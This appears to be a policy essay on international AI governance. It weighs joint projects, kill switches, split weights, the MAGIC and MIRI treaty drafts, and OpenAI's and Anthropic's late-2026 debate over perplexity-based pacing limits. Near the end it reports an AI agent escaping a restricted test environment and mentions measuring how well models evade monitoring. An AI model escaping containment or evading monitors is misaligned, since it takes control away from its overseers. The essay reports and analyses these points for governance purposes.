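Forethought suggests that a project limited to the Five Eyes countries would have fewer problems with trust and with sharing sensitive information. Britain's experience in December 2026 gives this some support. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the centre had learned of the new cryptographic discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). American, British and Australian agencies called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography (Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

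Britain could confirm that the discovery was new and valid. But when journalists asked Whitehouse who had made it and why the details were secret, he referred them to the NSA. Under the Five Eyes arrangement, the United States can share a secret safely when it wants to, but it does not have to. The Commerce Department's June order likewise covered every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries.

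Limiting membership to close allies would make theft less likely, but would do little to keep the leader from leaving. The United States, Britain and Canada were already close intelligence partners in 1946, yet Congress shut Britain and Canada out of work on the bomb. MacAskill's founding group also has to include four chip-making countries outside the Five Eyes, because without them the allies would lose much of their bargaining power.

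### Could an international staff keep secrets?

Bostrom objects that a "CERN for AGI" would face "formidable challenges in terms of information security". Its staff would come from all over the world, and some might have diplomatic protection. He asks how it could stop them from stealing ideas, code or models before the models were safe. He thinks preventing theft would be hard even for a coalition of allies.

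Two scientists whom Britain sent to work on the wartime atomic project spied for the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission, passed on detailed information about the plutonium bomb. The Americans had relied on Britain to vet him. The other was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in the Canadian part of the project. His exposure in early 1946 hardened opinion in Congress while it was debating the McMahon Act, which restricted sharing atomic information with other countries. Fuchs's confession in 1950 set back talks on restoring cooperation. A leak can therefore give the secret to a rival and also give the leading country a reason to exclude its partners.

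A purely American project would have leaked too, since Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both Americans, passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. The risk depends on how many people know a secret and how well they have been vetted, and nationality is only part of that. One well-guarded joint project might leak less than several companies with separate copies of similar technology. In his design for an international project, published by Forethought, MacAskill expects a monopoly to make model weights easier to protect, but admits that more participating countries could make security harder.

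His plan to hire a company would avoid one form of Bostrom's problem, since most of the technical staff could work for a single vetted contractor. In Bostrom's own model, foreigners could buy shares in AGI Corp without seeing its code, and the US government could insist on vetting its technical staff.

The founders in MacAskill's design would still have to vote on whether to release a model, so they would need to know what it could do. Suppose a new model could find weaknesses in the cryptography that banks and armies use. If each of nine governments independently had a 3% chance per year of leaking that fact, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24% per year. The project could limit the evidence to a few cleared experts from each country, but their governments would then be voting largely on trust.

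### Tiered access and monitoring of military use

Tiered access would give a few founding countries full technical knowledge and let others use the models without seeing the weights. Companies already sell AI this way. Similarly, plants in France and the United States use Urenco's type of centrifuge as a "black box", which their operators may run but not take apart.

Giving most members access to a model but not its weights protects the technology reasonably well against customers. It does less for members who fear the leader, since a country that only has access can lose it overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. The leader can also break away more easily, because the other members could not carry on without it.

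Forethought also hopes that AI could monitor how members use the models and stop them from using the project's base models for military purposes. This would first require distinguishing military uses from civilian ones, but a supermarket and an army might both ask a model to schedule trucks or find faults in software. The December discoveries are an even harder case, because the companies made them while checking what their own models could do before release. If a rule against military work stopped such tests, the models would be less safe, but exempting the tests would permit research that intelligence agencies want.

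Members would also have to let the monitor see what their defence ministries asked the model. The United States is unlikely to accept that for classified work. It faced the same problem with satellites in the 1960s and built its own. Its armed forces would probably want their own unmonitored copy of the model, and Bostrom expects the host government to demand full access to the most capable systems. A treaty could openly allow each founder a military copy, but the project would then be sharing a weapon among its founders.

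### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's kill switches and divided encryption keys are meant to stop the United States from seizing the project after it has built AGI. In terms of the leader's choice, they make an attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a failed attempt would leave the leader with nothing and still cost it 300. In the military case in the table, it would then stay as long as its chance of success was below about 48%:

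6,000 > 13,000p − 300, so p < 0.48

A kill switch that worked 60% of the time would be good enough, since a seizure by the host would then have a 40% chance of success, but one that worked 30% of the time would not. The safeguards can therefore be imperfect, but the host must believe they will probably work, even though it controls the hardware and can study it for years.

The allies' threat to use the switch would be credible against an open seizure, because by then they would have little left to lose. The threat would be much weaker if the leader secretly copied the weights. It could then keep the project running while it trained a better model elsewhere, and its partners might have no reason to act until it was too late.

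In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could arm them without a code. These locks protected the United States against misuse by its allies or its own soldiers. MacAskill's proposal would need a lock that the allies hold over the United States. They would have to install it before AGI existed, when the United States could still refuse.

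Bostrom also suggests keeping some model weights abroad, so that a government seizing the company would not get everything. If other founders held complete copies of the weights, rather than parts of them, and enough chips to run them, the leader could still take its own copy but would no longer have sole control. Losing sole control would remove much of the reward for breaking away, as Britain's own bomb did by 1958. Sharing complete copies would also create more copies to steal and more governments that could misuse one. Splitting the weights reduces those dangers, but makes the first government to reassemble them more powerful.

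### Could defence outrun attack?

Forethought's most hopeful suggestion is that AI might help defenders more than attackers, or help them first. Sole control would then be worth less, and countries might be more willing to share.

The example of cryptography is somewhat encouraging for joint ventures. Replacements for the weak systems existed before the companies found the weaknesses, and Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Two companies also made discoveries separately, which suggests that neither could have counted on keeping such knowledge to itself for long. Partners have little reason to break up an alliance over a secret that rivals will soon find for themselves.

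But replacing vulnerable systems takes time, and an attacker needs only one that has not been replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain has set a deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. Until then, anyone who knows the weaknesses has an advantage over those who do not, including allies.

New encryption also can't protect messages already intercepted. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it once AI breakthroughs mature (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). A member of a joint project could do the same with its partners' messages.

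## Can a joint venture do without the powers the Baruch Plan asked for?

Kill switches and split weights might stop a member from seizing a joint project, but they would not stop a country or company from building the same AI elsewhere. Bostrom raises this problem about both a "CERN for AGI" and an "Intelsat for AGI". A very large international project would absorb a good part of the world's chips and researchers, but he doubts that governments today could agree on one big enough to have a commanding lead.

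A joint venture doesn't need power over outsiders for some purposes. CERN's founders wanted good accelerators, and other people's accelerators did them no harm. Airbus's founders wanted a competitor to Boeing. A European laboratory or a middle-power AI company could succeed in a world full of rivals, as long as its members got useful models from it. But MacAskill and Brundage hope a joint project could slow down at dangerous moments, which it can do only if no rival is close behind.

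A venture that is meant to end a race therefore needs exclusivity, and exclusivity is hard to maintain without inspection. A member that trains a frontier model in secret gains most when all the others keep their promises, so each member will want proof that the others have stopped. Inspection in turn achieves little unless a member that breaks the rules loses something. If d is the chance of detecting a breach, L is what the guilty member would lose and B is what it would gain, then breaking the rules is a bad bet when

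d × L > B

Suppose a secret project is worth 90 to the country running it. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching it, any penalty above 100 is enough to deter the country. If they have only a 20% chance, the penalty has to be above 450. A venture with mild penalties therefore needs very good inspectors.

### Adding a ban to the laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, openly accept all of this. They would create one highly secure laboratory, the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty, order cloud companies to prevent such runs, and check one another's enforcement. They would also track AI chips and refuse to supply chips, designs or chipmaking equipment to non-members and to members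 that broke the rules.

The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger models only if it could prove the first ones safe. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and researchers who leaked secrets could go to prison. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a possible site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. They expect the first products to be scientific and medical discoveries, which the laboratory could share with every member at little extra cost. Most members would take part in the ban and receive the benefits without seeing the most sensitive research.

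MAGIC would treat large training runs as the Acheson–Lilienthal report treated uranium mines, so that any run outside the common body would be a violation. But the Authority proposed in 1946 would have owned the dangerous plants, while MAGIC's members and their companies would keep their data centres, because people need them to run the models they already use. The same chips can train a new model, so inspectors would have to find out what owners were doing inside a legal building, a task the 1946 plan was designed to avoid.

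Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to their proposal. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries could start with national bans and turn them into a treaty later. They also don't explain how members would vote, although someone would have to decide when a model was safe enough for the laboratory to build a stronger one.

The merger proposal by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, which the Future of Life Institute described, would leave control to a second body, an International AI Agency. The agency would check how countries used their chips and supervise how the single training facility shared its models. In the 1946 plan, the Authority's own engineers would have done most of the inspecting. Separating the inspectors from the facility's staff would keep them from checking their own colleagues, but they might know less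 than the people they were checking, which the 1946 consultants particularly wanted to avoid.

Belfield's agency would rely on chip imports for enforcement, since only countries that had accepted its checks could build up large stocks. That should work well against a country that has to buy its chips abroad, but less well against China, which can make some of its own. The United States imports most of its leading chips from Taiwan, but Taiwan depends on American military support and would be very reluctant to stop supplying them.

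### A ban without a laboratory

If most of the benefit comes from the ban, governments might not need the laboratory at all. The forum post that calls a CERN for AI a distraction makes a similar argument. It holds that AI safety is short of enforcement and political will rather than research, so another laboratory would not supply what is missing. The post would support a merger of the leading companies if it came with a credible pause.

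The post puts red lines first and an inspectorate second, much as the EU passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold and later set up an office to administer it. The post also points out that companies promised in the Seoul commitments to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for international oversight. This is some evidence that they would accept an inspectorate more readily than a merger. It is not very strong, because each company chooses its own thresholds under the Seoul commitments, and a speech in favor of an inspectorate does not commit a company to accepting one.

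A group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has written the kind of treaty this approach would need. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Their main rules are:

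- nobody may carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars;
- runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who may examine the code and data;
- anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips must keep it in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor it.

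The limit on unmonitored chips makes the other two rules enforceable. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. At full speed, these chips perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they would need about a week for a run of 10²² operations and about two years for one of 10²⁴. Anyone who wanted to break the ban would need a much larger cluster, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

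This protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it in a week on chips that nobody was monitoring. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the limit over time. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and would monitor the research through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers.

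The MIRI draft is stricter about research than the Baruch Plan. Baruch's Authority would have continued to study atomic explosives, but under the draft nobody could do the forbidden research. Scher and colleagues accept that bans on research are normally a bad idea, and that their treaty would mean giving up the American lead in AI and some useful technology. They say neither government is worried enough to sign it yet, so they propose to start with transparency measures and work up to the full treaty.

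The conditions they suggest for ending the halt include a globally monitored joint project that proceeds cautiously, along with years of success in solving alignment problems. A shared laboratory might therefore come at the end of their plan, once the rules were working.

### How much of the Baruch Plan comes back?

| | Baruch Plan | Hausenloy and colleagues | Future of Life Institute | Scher and colleagues |
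|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Authority owns or manages all dangerous atomic work | One laboratory has a monopoly on advanced AI; chips elsewhere keep their owners | One facility does all frontier training | No common laboratory; chips keep their owners |
| Inspection | By the Authority | By members, of one another | By a separate agency | By a technical body and by American and Chinese inspectors |
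| Sanctions | Penalties fixed in the treaty | Loss of chips and chipmaking equipment | Limits on chip imports | Loss of chips, economic sanctions, then stronger measures |
| Veto | None over punishment | Left open | Left open | The United States and China each have one |
| Who is bound | All states necessary for success | Members, with chip controls on outsiders | Countries that want large stocks of chips | Members, who also act against outsiders |

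The table supports scepticism about the joint-venture approach. Writers may start from CERN because it sounds more agreeable than the Baruch Plan, but once they want their laboratory to be the only one, they need a ban, inspectors and a way to punish cheats. MAGIC is a Baruch-style authority, and even MacAskill's version of Intelsat includes a ban on large training runs outside the project.

But the Baruch Plan's Authority was supposed to develop atomic energy as well as control it, so in a sense it was a joint venture with a monopoly and enforcement powers. The AI proposals combine the same elements in different proportions. A government can therefore draw on both CERN and the Baruch Plan, but it has to decide how much control to attach to whatever its joint venture produces.

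The veto is the clearest departure from Baruch. Scher and colleagues would set up a council with the United States and China as its first members, and both would have to agree before it adopted a proposal. Each could also overrule the technical body. A country that broke the treaty could then stop the council from responding, which is what Baruch feared. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries collect their own intelligence and verify compliance independently, so neither has to wait for the council to detect a violation. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that the veto Baruch fought over had little strategic value, this concession may be sensible, because it would give up little and might persuade both countries to sign.

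### Could benefits replace punishment?

Even if a joint venture needs some of the powers Baruch asked for, it may have gentler ways to exercise them. Baruch wanted to treat violations as international crimes. A joint venture can instead withhold things a country wants, such as chips, profits, access to models and trade in AI products. A country that stayed outside would lose these benefits but would not be treated as a criminal.

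In Bostrom's model of open investment, the United States could also offer shares with extra votes to countries that agreed to restrict chip exports to its rivals. He admits that such investments would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects, though they might make those projects smaller or less urgent. He thinks this could change if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing to build AGI was extremely dangerous, because rivals might then prefer to stop and rely on a project they partly owned.

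The United States could also create a monopoly at home without a treaty, by requiring a licence to develop AGI and giving one to only one company. It could then press other countries to ban competing projects and use its influence over chip supplies against those that refused. This would be quicker than negotiating with everybody, but it would still rely on pressure for control. One government would set the rules instead of an international authority, and foreign shareholders would have no vote on the ban, though they might have votes in the company.

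A joint venture that could cut off chips and payments after a breach might win consent where the Baruch Plan did not. In 1946 Gromyko insisted on a veto over sanctions. If the cutoff followed automatically, members might not need to agree on who could punish whom. They could also start sharing benefits early, whereas Baruch asked the Soviet Union to accept controls before the United States gave up its bombs. These differences shouldn't be given too much weight, because Stalin wanted his own bomb and would probably have refused a friendlier offer too.

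The gentler tools would most affect countries that depend on others for AI. They would affect China less, since it has strong models and makes some of its own chips. The members also could not switch off chips a country had already installed, unless they had built in a way to do so.

A joint venture could probably do without the punishments Baruch asked for if most of its members cared about its benefits, but it would need inspection if its purpose was to end a race. Taking away a country's share of the profits is a milder penalty than those Baruch wanted, so by the arithmetic at the start of this section, the venture would need a higher chance of catching cheats.

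### Agreed limits without a common project

In late 2026 two of the leading companies began to discuss a way to slow AI down without a joint laboratory or a treaty. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits on their models and not cross any of them until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these could loosen as safeguards improve. They also value competition between companies, because it gives people a choice and helps keep any one company from gaining too much power. That is a reason to limit the companies' models without merging the companies.

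Altman and Brockman argue that developers need shared rules because cautious ones otherwise fall behind. They say that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin 2026) points out that their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to those that didn't. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes 2026) calls the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

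OpenAI wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Before each word in a passage, the model assigns a probability p to the word that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over the passage, and its perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so developers would agree not to go below a certain figure.

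Four days after OpenAI's post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to work on common measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss doesn't measure what models learn after pre-training through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

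Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as useful. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If one word in a hundred contains a Z, and the model gives such words a chance of one in a million instead of one in ten, its loss rises by 0.01 × ln(100,000), or about 0.115, and its perplexity rises by about 12%. The developer could then train a better model without crossing the limit.

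Kaplan worries that a limit on pre-training would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models behave in unintended ways. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open models with the same underlying perplexity and found that their abilities still improved about half as fast as the best open models' did. If that result also holds for the leading companies, a limit would make twelve months of progress take about 23 months at most. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly because companies under a limit would put more effort into other kinds of training. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would help somewhat but prefer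 other ways of slowing development, or a combination.

Kaplan also wants a combination. He would track the abilities of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures would be harder to cheat on than loss alone, but also harder for outsiders to check. A competitor could not confirm them from a published graph. Inspectors would have to test the models before release and examine how the company used them in its own research, and companies might be as reluctant to admit inspectors as governments were in 1946.

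Earlier in the year, Altman and Pachocki had proposed an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects and slow them down when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Such an organisation could do the checking without owning a laboratory or training a model, but the companies would have to let it see their laboratories and models.
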